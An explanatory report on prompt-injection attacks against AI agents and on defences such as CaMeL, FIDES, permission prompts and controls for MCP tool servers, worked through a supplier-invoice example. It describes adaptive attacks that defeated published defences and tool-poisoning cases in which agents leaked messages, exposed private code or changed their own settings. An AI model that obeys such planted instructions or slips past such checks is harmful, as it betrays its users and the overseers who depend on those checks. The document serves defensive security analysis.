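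The gains have continued and have reached cheaper models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes a similar improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic designed Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive work, so a company might well choose a model like it for invoices.

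In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that collects scores on one benchmark, listed an attack success rate of 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest of five models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 10.7%. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a test of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding vulnerabilities, but if the claim is right, a company that had consulted only the other benchmarks would have concluded that the model was immune.

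A score of zero should also be read carefully. If the true success rate were 2.3%, 129 independent tests would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The Opus 5 browser result is therefore compatible with a rate of one in fifty, even if the 129 scenarios resemble what a particular company will face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

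Comparing developers is harder still. Opus 4.6 alone ranged from 0% in a restricted coding environment to 78.6% in computer use, each over 200 attempts. A gap between OpenAI and Anthropic figures could therefore come from the model, the task, the safeguards or the number of attempts. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that is meant to address this problem. It uses adaptive attacks and changes one factor while holding the others constant. A company choosing a model needs results of this kind, preferably from a task close to its own.

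### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. Ten were for prompt injection, and two were mainly for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Their developers had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

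The 12 included every method described above except the instruction hierarchy:

- Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.
- Meta SecAlign went from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested, and one of its inventors, Chawin Sitawarin, was among the people who broke it.
- Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

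A cleverer defence, MELON, did little better. It runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call again, the call was probably prompted by the returned text rather than the user. Attacks that took no account of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks designed with knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

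The study also included a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. One success among hundreds of people was enough to count, so the result shows that an attack was possible in every case, but it is weak evidence of how likely one fraudster with one email is to succeed.

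Many of the texts that got past the classifiers read like ordinary office business, with no obvious attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a classifier could catch them only by also flagging a lot more harmless text. That would be a problem for the manufacturer, whose incoming mail is nearly all ordinary office business. The researchers still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop simple attacks.

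The test favoured the attacker in some respects. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also gave the automated attack each classifier's confidence score, whereas a fraudster who emails the manufacturer would usually learn only whether any money arrived. But a fraudster can practise on copies of the same model and classifier first, and the study's human competitors also had only limited feedback. The study is strong evidence that none of these defences gives a guarantee, but weaker evidence about how often attacks on a real company would work.

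Other tests had similar results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defences they tried, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes giving the code of three defences, including MELON, to AI coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants worked out the defences' hidden assumptions and wrote attacks that raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. An attacker may therefore no longer need much expertise to adapt an attack.

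### Do the newer models escape this?

The 2026 figures, many of them below 3%, and the 96% figure may both be right, because the tests allowed very different amounts of effort. A model that withstands 15 attempts could still fail on the thousandth, and Nasr and colleagues had the resources to keep trying. Running their attacks at full strength on the late-2026 models would show how much of the difference is due to better models and how much to shorter tests.

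There is reason to think some of the improvement is due to better models. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained defences to training with fixed or weak attacks. Image-recognition researchers had met the same problem years earlier, and the only training that gave real robustness generated new attacks against the model as it learned. Large developers have the resources to do this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) already treated tests with non-adaptive attacks as a separate category.

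But more training data is not enough. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A red team (testers who play the attacker) can produce thousands of successful texts that all repeat one attack. A model trained on them could learn to recognise that attack and little else. A company that reads "trained on 100,000 attacks" in a sales brochure should ask how many of those attacks were different from each other.

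People also keep finding ways to hijack agents. Gray Swan ran a public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States, in which competitors had to hijack an agent and hide it from the user. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model tested.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, which is close to the NCSC's view. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people. The guidance advises developers to limit the damage from successful attacks rather than rely on catching every malicious input.

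### What 1% means after a hundred emails

Repeated attempts add up against a model just as they do against a filter that stops 95% of malicious emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If training cut the rate per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts would fall to about 10%. That's a worthwhile gain, but an attacker could raise the chance back to about 63% by sending 1,000 emails.

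Independence is a strong assumption, and the answer changes a great deal without it. Suppose a fraudster has written 100 different emails, one that always works and 99 that never do, so an email picked at random succeeds 1% of the time. If the fraudster picks one at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of success is still 1%, but sending each email once makes success certain. The average success rate per email is 1% in both cases, and the 63% calculated by assuming independence lies between the two results.

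The attempts against Opus 4.6 were far from independent. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have reached about 79%, but in Anthropic's test it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. This is probably because the model was weak in some situations and solid in others, so many of the later attempts were made in situations where it was never going to fail. A buyer who applied the formula to the single-attempt rate would have been too pessimistic about this model.

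But attackers can learn from failed attempts, which is how the adaptive attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. An email that has already worked on one customer of a popular model is also much more than 1% likely to work on the next. So a success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks, however low, is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed in the second month of a campaign.

### Reading email and making payments

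The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on how much harm one can do. If the manufacturer received 1,000 emails with planted instructions in a year and the assistant obeyed 1% of them, ten attacks would succeed.

If the assistant only reads and summarises mail for the clerk, each successful attack might produce a misleading summary that takes $50 of staff time to correct. The yearly cost is $500, which most companies would accept. This estimate holds only if the assistant can't send anything out, because a single leak like EchoLeak could cost far more than $50.

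If the assistant can change bank details and release payments by itself, each success could divert a payment the size of the Portuguese invoice. Ten such payments would cost $88,000. At 1,000 planted instructions a year, the assistant would have to obey no more than one in 17,600 to bring the loss back to $500 a year. At ten a year, the limit would be one in 176. Nobody publishes how many planted instructions reach company mailboxes, so the manufacturer can't tell which target it has to meet.

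It also could not easily check that a model met the stricter limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 17,600, a tester would need about 53,000 independent attempts with no successful attacks, using attacks as good as those criminals will use. The published tests are much smaller, and several recorded successful attacks. A failure rate around 1% is therefore acceptable for an assistant that reads mail and reports to a clerk, but far too high for one that pays suppliers, unless something other than the model can stop the payment.

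## Can the surrounding system contain a hijacked model?

Ordinary software can block a payment even when an email has misled the model. Engineers who use such controls assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, so they limit the damage with fixed rules outside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a May 2026 paper, argues that model-centred defences are unlikely to be reliable against powerful attackers. In a September release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Steve Wilson likewise recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around it.

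The hard part is doing this while still letting the assistant record a bill after reading a supplier's email. The best-known solution is to have one model plan the work and another read the email.

### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed this arrangement in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. They called it CaMeL, for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to email a colleague. For the Portuguese invoice it would work like this:

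1. A "privileged" model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the supplier's text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the email, extracts the amount and invoice number, converts the sum, looks up the supplier's bank account in the accounting system and records the bill.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email. It returns the values the program needs in a set form, such as a number for the amount. The program stores them as variables, and the privileged model never sees what they contain.
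3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and tracks the origin of every value. The €8,000 carries a tag showing that it came from an outside email, and the dollar figure calculated from it inherits the tag.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the clerk.

The designers call the tags capabilities. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it, unlike the capabilities in Hardy's paper, which grant access to an object.

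The program exists before either model reads any outside text, so a planted instruction can't add a step to it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, meaning that the agent stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

### A request to pay a new account

Suppose the supplier's email includes a request to pay into a new bank account. The program determines whether CaMeL stops the attack, and at which step.

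If the program takes the account number from the accounting system, the attack has failed by the end of step 1. The email may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't change anything, and the program has no step that updates bank details.

The privileged model might instead write a program that takes the account number from the invoice, since invoices usually include one. An attacker who wrote the email could then redirect the payment without adding a step to the program. Willison's earlier "dual LLM" design, which CaMeL builds on, had this gap. CaMeL closes it at step 4 if the company has a policy of paying only accounts in its supplier records. The tag shows that the number came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment or refers it to the clerk.

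A third possibility is that the clerk types, "Process this invoice and update the supplier's details if anything has changed." A faithful program now includes a call that changes bank details, with the new number taken from the email. The clerk asked for that step, so control-flow integrity offers no protection. Everything depends on the policy for that one field:

- If the policy bars values from emails, the interpreter blocks the change.
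- If the policy allows them with approval, the clerk gets a request to confirm.
- If nobody wrote a policy for the field, the fraudster's account goes into the supplier's record and CaMeL has worked as designed.

The interpreter can't distinguish a genuine change of bank from a fraudulent one, so the manufacturer's best policy is probably to accept a new account number only after finance has logged a confirming phone call somewhere the assistant can't write to.

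### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) and attacks planted in the data that tools return. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests mostly support this claim for the attacks, but they show that CaMeL can leave much of the legitimate work undone. *ATrust* (2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent and reports each setting separately.

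| Test | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ATrust*, banking | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.75% | 0% | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| *ATrust*, travel | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.71% | 0.71% | 55% | 5% |

In banking, which has only 16 tasks, the agent completed one fewer with CaMeL. In travel it completed ten fewer out of 20, even though hardly any attacks had succeeded there without CaMeL. Across all four settings, with attacks under way, the share of tasks completed fell from 61.5% to 37.0%. The overall figure doesn't show the difference between settings, which matters for accounts payable because that work is closer to banking than to travel.

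This test probably shows CaMeL at its worst, because it used a small, old model and was run by researchers proposing a rival defence, who had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues had the opposite interest, since one of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped design CaMeL. They tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work in which a main agent delegates to specialised ones. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

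Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data, and the data then called for a step that the program didn't contain. An ordinary agent would have changed its plan after reading the data. If the Portuguese invoice turned out to be a duplicate, for example, CaMeL could handle it only when the program already included a step for duplicates.

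The same researchers adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, but nearly all the successes were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these results may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger, adaptive ones. If so, CaMeL's advantage with a new model is that its protection doesn't depend on how clever the attack is, and a benchmark of fixed attacks can't show that advantage.

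A less strict system completes more tasks but lets more attacks succeed. *Kairos* (2026) compared CaMeL, with its policies switched on, with Progent, which limits an agent's privileges but doesn't hide outside text from the planning model. In two sets of tests, CaMeL completed about 41% and 37% of tasks while under attack, and Progent completed about 58% and 70%. Attacks succeeded 0.2% and 0.4% of the time against CaMeL, and 11.5% and 5.4% of the time against Progent.

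CaMeL is harder to use when an agent operates a screen, because the program has to include steps for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Their programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. Longer programs and calls to a second model both use more tokens, although Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged one.

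CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. It protects one agent at a time. If the manufacturer had a mail agent that passed summaries to a payments agent, the second agent would treat each summary as a request from its user, so a supplier's sentence could become an instruction. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an average of 0.2% of attacks still succeeded against CaMeL, all for this reason. They fixed the problem by making agents pass instructions and data separately. They also report a finding by Garby and colleagues that the interpreter sometimes loses track of where a value came from when untrusted data decides which branch of the program runs.

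### Other ways to limit an agent

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs recommended in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
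|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any task that is not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Changing the plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Comparing documents freely |
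| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Direct sight of the text it is acting on |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program in advance, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program did not foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that might have improved the answer |

The manufacturer could use map-reduce to sort its mailbox. A separate model would read each email and answer only whether it contained an invoice. A malicious email could make the model misclassify it, but it couldn't affect how the system handled any other email.

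Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler and needs no new architecture. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes changes inside a company's own systems, so it also covers an attack that diverts a payment.

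The accounts-payable assistant has all three properties. If the company removed the first, the assistant could read only mail from senders the company trusts, which wouldn't help if a criminal had broken into a supplier's mailbox. Without the second, it couldn't use the accounts. The practical choice is to restrict the third, so that the assistant prepares payments and the clerk releases them, although the company then loses some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

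CaMeL's tags belong to an older field called information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where it may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places CaMeL in this tradition alongside FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One says whether an outsider could have influenced it, and anything derived from untrusted data is itself untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If R(x) is the set of people allowed to read x, then for a text that combines x and y,

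R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Only people allowed to read both sources can read the result. Suppose the clerk, the manager and the supplier are allowed to read an invoice, but only the clerk and the manager are allowed to read the company's notes on that supplier's prices. Only the clerk and the manager could then read a summary of both, and the software would block an attempt to email it to the supplier.

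FIDES also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but it can pass the model a very limited answer, such as yes or no, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. The model can then use what it learns from an email to choose its next step, which it can't do if the whole plan is fixed in advance.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. But even without an attack, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. Most of the failures they examined were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policies exist to stop an agent from doing that with untrusted text. A policy can treat paying an invoice in much the same way, so a company would have to decide which fields of an invoice its assistant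 may act on.

### Approval by a person

All of these designs may ask a person to approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Nearly all of those actions may be harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

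The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk who might have to explain a missing $8,800. Anthropic also used the results to promote its alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and other evidence also suggests weaknesses in user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

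An automated check that replaces the person can miss attacks, as other classifiers do. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's check still missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks after improvements. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what users had requested, though the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

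People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of permission requests. Some of those plan rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people do read plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan as one way to reduce fatigue, and notes that users are essentially guessing when asked only "Allow this action?"

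This is a reason for the manufacturer's system to request approval rarely and to show the clerk plenty of detail when it does. Suppose the manufacturer processes 400 invoices a week and three of them give a new bank account. If the clerk has to approve every invoice, those three are easy to miss. If the system requests approval only for account changes, the clerk sees three prompts a week, and each can show the old account, the new one and the email requesting the change. The prompt could also require the clerk to enter the result of the phone call, so that a click isn't enough.

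An approval must also apply to the exact action that the person saw. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which a trusted program calculates a code from the full request, including the recipient and the version of the document. A second trusted program checks the code just before acting, so a hijacked agent can't get approval to send an invoice to a manager and then substitute another address. In Ma and Schmid's own tests, SecureClaw let through 0.64% of AgentDojo attacks and completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 31.5% and 70.1% for an undefended agent.

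### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard is meant to let a company that uses assistants from several vendors avoid rewriting its rules for each one. It first appeared in May 2026 as an open, vendor-neutral standard, with the agent-security company Zenity as its press contact. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

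The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms provide "hooks", points at which separate software can inspect what an agent is doing and apply a policy. Companies write the policies as statements of what they allow and can move them from one agent framework to another. The manufacturer could, in principle, write one rule against changing bank details on the basis of an email and apply it to every assistant that supports the standard.

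This would help with a limit that CaMeL's designers acknowledge, which is that somebody has to write and maintain the security policies. A common format reduces the repetition, but the company still has to know that the bank-details field needs a rule. A hook before a tool call also lacks CaMeL's record of where a value came from, unless the agent platform tracks it.

### Wrong answers that break no rule

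Containment limits what an agent does, but some attacks only need to change what it reports. In CaMeL, the supplier's email could lead the quarantined model to return €9,000 instead of €8,000. The program would record the bill as planned, to the right supplier and account, and the company would overpay by €1,000 unless someone compared the invoice with the order. Ma and Schmid accept a similar limit for SecureClaw and don't claim that every action a policy allows is what the user wanted.

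False data can also affect which of the steps already in the plan are run, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a program might release bills that a manager has approved and hold all others. If it relies on the email to determine whether a bill was approved, a false statement there is enough to get the bill released. A better program would look up the approval in the accounting system.

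Summaries are harder to protect because there may be no action to check. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. In the accounts-payable case, a summary might tell the clerk that the finance department has already verified the new bank account, and the clerk might then change the payment details by hand. Meta also says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer.

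Benchmarks treat such cases inconsistently. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that booked the hotel its user had asked for but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended another. AgentDojo scored this as a successful attack, while the paper classes it as a permitted flow of information. Costa and colleagues did not count some attacks that only altered text, so their figure of zero doesn't mean every message was accurate.

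The guarantees also depend on tool descriptions being trustworthy. CaMeL's privileged model reads them before it writes the program, and Costa and colleagues explicitly treat them as trusted. The planning model therefore reads the currency converter's description directly, even though it never sees the supplier's email.

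## Is a tool server a supplier or a source of untrusted text?

The firm that runs the currency converter supplies the manufacturer with a service, as a courier or a payroll bureau does, and also writes some of the text the model uses to choose its actions. Its server could leak invoices or its tool description could contain a harmful sentence, and either problem can occur without the other. The description may go unread if procurement vets the converter only as a supplier, and the handling of data may go unchecked if the security team looks only at the text.

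### Instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs, a security company, publicly described tool poisoning in April 2025. The hidden instruction can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the descriptions of all connected tools are already in its context. The converter's description could therefore affect the assistant even when every invoice is in dollars and nothing needs converting.

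A tool's description could also change how the assistant uses other tools. The NSA paper, published in May 2026, describes an Invariant Labs demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious tool's description changed how the agent used the trusted server, and the agent leaked the user's messages without notice or approval. The malicious server didn't need a WhatsApp login, because the agent already had one. In accounts payable, the converter's description might include a claim that all foreign payments have to go through a particular bank account.

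The demonstration also included a rug pull, in which the malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* explains that this is easiest for a remote server, whose operator can change a description at any moment or on a timer. A local server, which the company installs as a package, changes only when someone installs an update, so there is time to inspect the new version, though Schneider thinks few people do.

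Tool metadata can be harmful without containing a suspicious sentence. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper by staff of companies that include Anthropic, Google and IBM, describes "full schema poisoning", in which an attacker alters the formal specification of a tool's inputs and outputs. For example, the converter's specification might include a new required field for the supplier's name. The assistant would probably fill it in, as it fills in the amount, and the converter's owner would learn whom the manufacturer buys from. A scanner that looks for commands in descriptions would find none, and some converters might have a legitimate reason to require the name.

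### Harmful text from an honest server

In May 2025, Invariant Labs showed that a trustworthy server could deliver an attack written by someone else. An outsider planted an instruction in a public note, which led a developer's agent using GitHub's server to publish parts of the developer's private code. The server combined all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Vetting GitHub as a supplier would not have prevented this. The server worked as its users had configured it, and its tool descriptions were accurate. The NSA paper treats the case mainly as a permissions failure, because users gave the server access to all their repositories, private and public. The attack worked because the model followed an outsider's instruction, and the damage was serious because one login gave access to every repository. If the agent had only had access to the public repository, it would have had nothing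 private to publish.

The Coalition for Secure AI cites a similar demonstration with Supabase, a database service. Text in a customer's support ticket could make a coding agent expose private tables through an MCP server with direct access to the database. The currency converter could create the same risk if its owner began adding market commentary from a news feed to each rate. Even an honest owner could then pass on an instruction planted by whoever wrote the commentary.

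### Failures that need no planted text

Other failures do not depend on a model reading text from the server. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a flaw in an MCP service from Asana, a project-management software company, let data leak between customers in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 companies. The coalition's paper also mentions a WordPress plugin whose MCP feature let users gain privileges they should not have had on more than 100,000 sites.

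A malicious server can also attack the software that connects to it. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* describes CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, a free program that links AI applications to remote servers. During login, a server could send a crafted web address, which mcp-remote passed to the operating system's command line, allowing the server's owner to run commands on the user's computer. This was an ordinary shell injection, and a software update fixed it.

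Sometimes the company connects to the wrong supplier. The NSA paper reports that some systems look up tools by name in public registries, so an attacker who registers the name of a company's internal tool may get their own code loaded instead. The risk is greater for the accounting tool than for the converter, because the company would give an impostor far more data.

Access tokens cause further problems. A token is a string that a server accepts as proof that whoever presents it may do certain things. Suppose the assistant logs in once and sends the same token to both of its servers. The converter's owner could then present that token to the accounting server and record bills as though it were the assistant. The missing check, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, is for each server to verify that a token was meant for it. The document also warns against token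 passthrough, in which a server forwards the token it received to another service, because this can turn the server into a confused deputy.

The current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification makes the check compulsory. A client has to name the server it wants a token for, and a server has to refuse tokens issued for any other server. A token issued for the right server can still grant too much access or last too long. The NSA paper criticizes the core specification for not requiring tokens to expire or be replaced, and it cites *Breaking the Protocol*, a 2026 study of the protocol's weaknesses by Maloyan and Namiot, on how much the specification leaves undefined.

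Server developers can make this worse by relying on the model to use tools safely. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a database tool that runs any command the model writes, when a tool that runs one prepared query would be enough. The manufacturer's own accounting server could offer "record a bill" and "hold for approval" as separate tools, and no tool for editing bank details. The supplier makes this decision too, and here the supplier is the company's finance-systems staff.

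### The dispute over commands on the user's machine

When a tool server runs on the user's own computer, the host starts it by running a command from a settings file, then exchanges text with it through standard input and output (stdio). In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this way of starting servers was a flaw at the core of the protocol. Anthropic's development kits pass whatever command is in the settings to the operating system without checking that it starts a tool server. If it doesn't, the command still runs before the host gets an error message.

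OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called the behaviour an architectural decision that every developer using the kits inherits. The company ran commands on six live platforms, and its reports of problems in well-known products led to ten entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. It wanted Anthropic to restrict the kits to a list of permitted commands, or to commands declared in a manifest.

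Anthropic declined. In a reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, the company called the behaviour an explicit part of how such servers work, said "this design does represent a secure default", and held developers responsible for cleaning the input. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy likewise lists this kind of attack among intentional behaviours that are not vulnerabilities, because the client starts the server as a local program and the two may have equal privileges anyway.

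TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. It says the main argument was that a universal standard shouldn't dictate what developers may run. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists the reasons vendors gave for rejecting OX's reports. Some said that their product exists to let users run code, some that they only supply the connection, and some that the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data but notes that an attacker could still use the computing power.

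The exposure figures need some care:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 150 million | Downloads of affected software |
| Up to 200,000 | OX's estimate of vulnerable installations |
| 7,374 | Public servers that OX found with an internet-wide search |
| 6 | Live platforms on which OX ran commands |
| 9 of 11 | Registries of MCP servers that accepted OX's malicious test entry |

Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the largest number doesn't reliably measure how many companies were at risk. The servers OX found amount to under 4% of its estimate. The registry result is smaller but more useful to a buyer, because it means a listing in a public registry is poor evidence that anyone has examined the server.

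Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, made the best case against OX's framing. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of another security company, accepted the research but pointed out that many developer tools, including Git, Docker and Jupyter notebooks, run commands from settings files, so by that standard they all have the flaw. Hirschberg ranked the tools by how strongly each checks with the user before running a command, and put MCP in the middle. Some features of common tools run commands as soon as someone opens a folder, without asking for confirmation.

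Hirschberg then conceded what is probably OX's most important point. Developers designed these tools assuming that a person would look at a settings file before the computer acted on it, but an AI agent can write such a file itself after reading a planted instruction. OX demonstrated this with Windsurf, a code editor, in which a malicious web page led the assistant to add a server to its own settings. The command ran without a click. The other editors in which OX found the problem required at least one click, and Cursor's developers gave that as their reason for regarding the behaviour as intended. In Forever Security's case, the planted file installed a server through Codex in much the same way.

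Anthropic is right that a program whose job is to start other programs must be able to run commands. OX has the better argument about who should check those commands, because leaving it to every developer produced a string of similar vulnerabilities. But OX's proposed list of permitted commands would be a weaker fix than it sounds, since OX's own researchers got around such lists in two products, Upsonic and Flowise, by passing harmful arguments to allowed commands.

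If the converter runs locally, the manufacturer is installing software by connecting it, and should put it through the same approval as any other program. Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* notes that the protocol's official guidance also treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk. The guidance calls for consent and sandboxing, so the two sides disagree more about who is at fault when a company skips precautions than about which precautions it should take.

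### What the tests measured

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven AI applications against four kinds of poisoned tool in November 2025. For each test they ran a malicious server on an isolated machine, connected the application and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The tool's description tried to make the agent do something else. Their verdicts were:

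| Aim of the poisoned tool | Blocked | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files containing credentials | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Log what the user does with other tools | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Show a link that hides its destination | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Download and run a script | 4 | 1 | 2 |

All four attacks succeeded against Cursor. Five of the seven applications didn't check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly. Some windows asking for the user's approval showed the tool's inputs on one long line, so a stolen password could be hidden unless the user scrolled sideways.

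Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their results only partly support this. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all used the same Claude model and still got different verdicts, so the application makes some difference. But Cursor used its default mixture of models, so either the application or the models could explain its poor result. Many of the attacks were blocked because the model refused, which the application's makers may not control. In two of the five cases where the disguised link failed, the application ran in a text-only terminal that can't show such links. The verdicts also come without success rates, so a "blocked" attack might succeed on a second attempt.

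The MCPTox benchmark tested models rather than applications. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, it tested agents running 20 models on 1,312 malicious cases, generated using three templates and 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3% of cases.

A refusal rate of 3% suggests that the models rarely recognised a poisoned description as an attack, which is understandable because models are supposed to act on tool descriptions. It doesn't mean that 97% of attacks worked, since an agent can fail to carry out a harmful instruction without refusing it. These models are old by now, and later ones resist instructions planted in web pages much better. But tests on web pages can't show whether the later models resist instructions planted in tool descriptions equally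 well.

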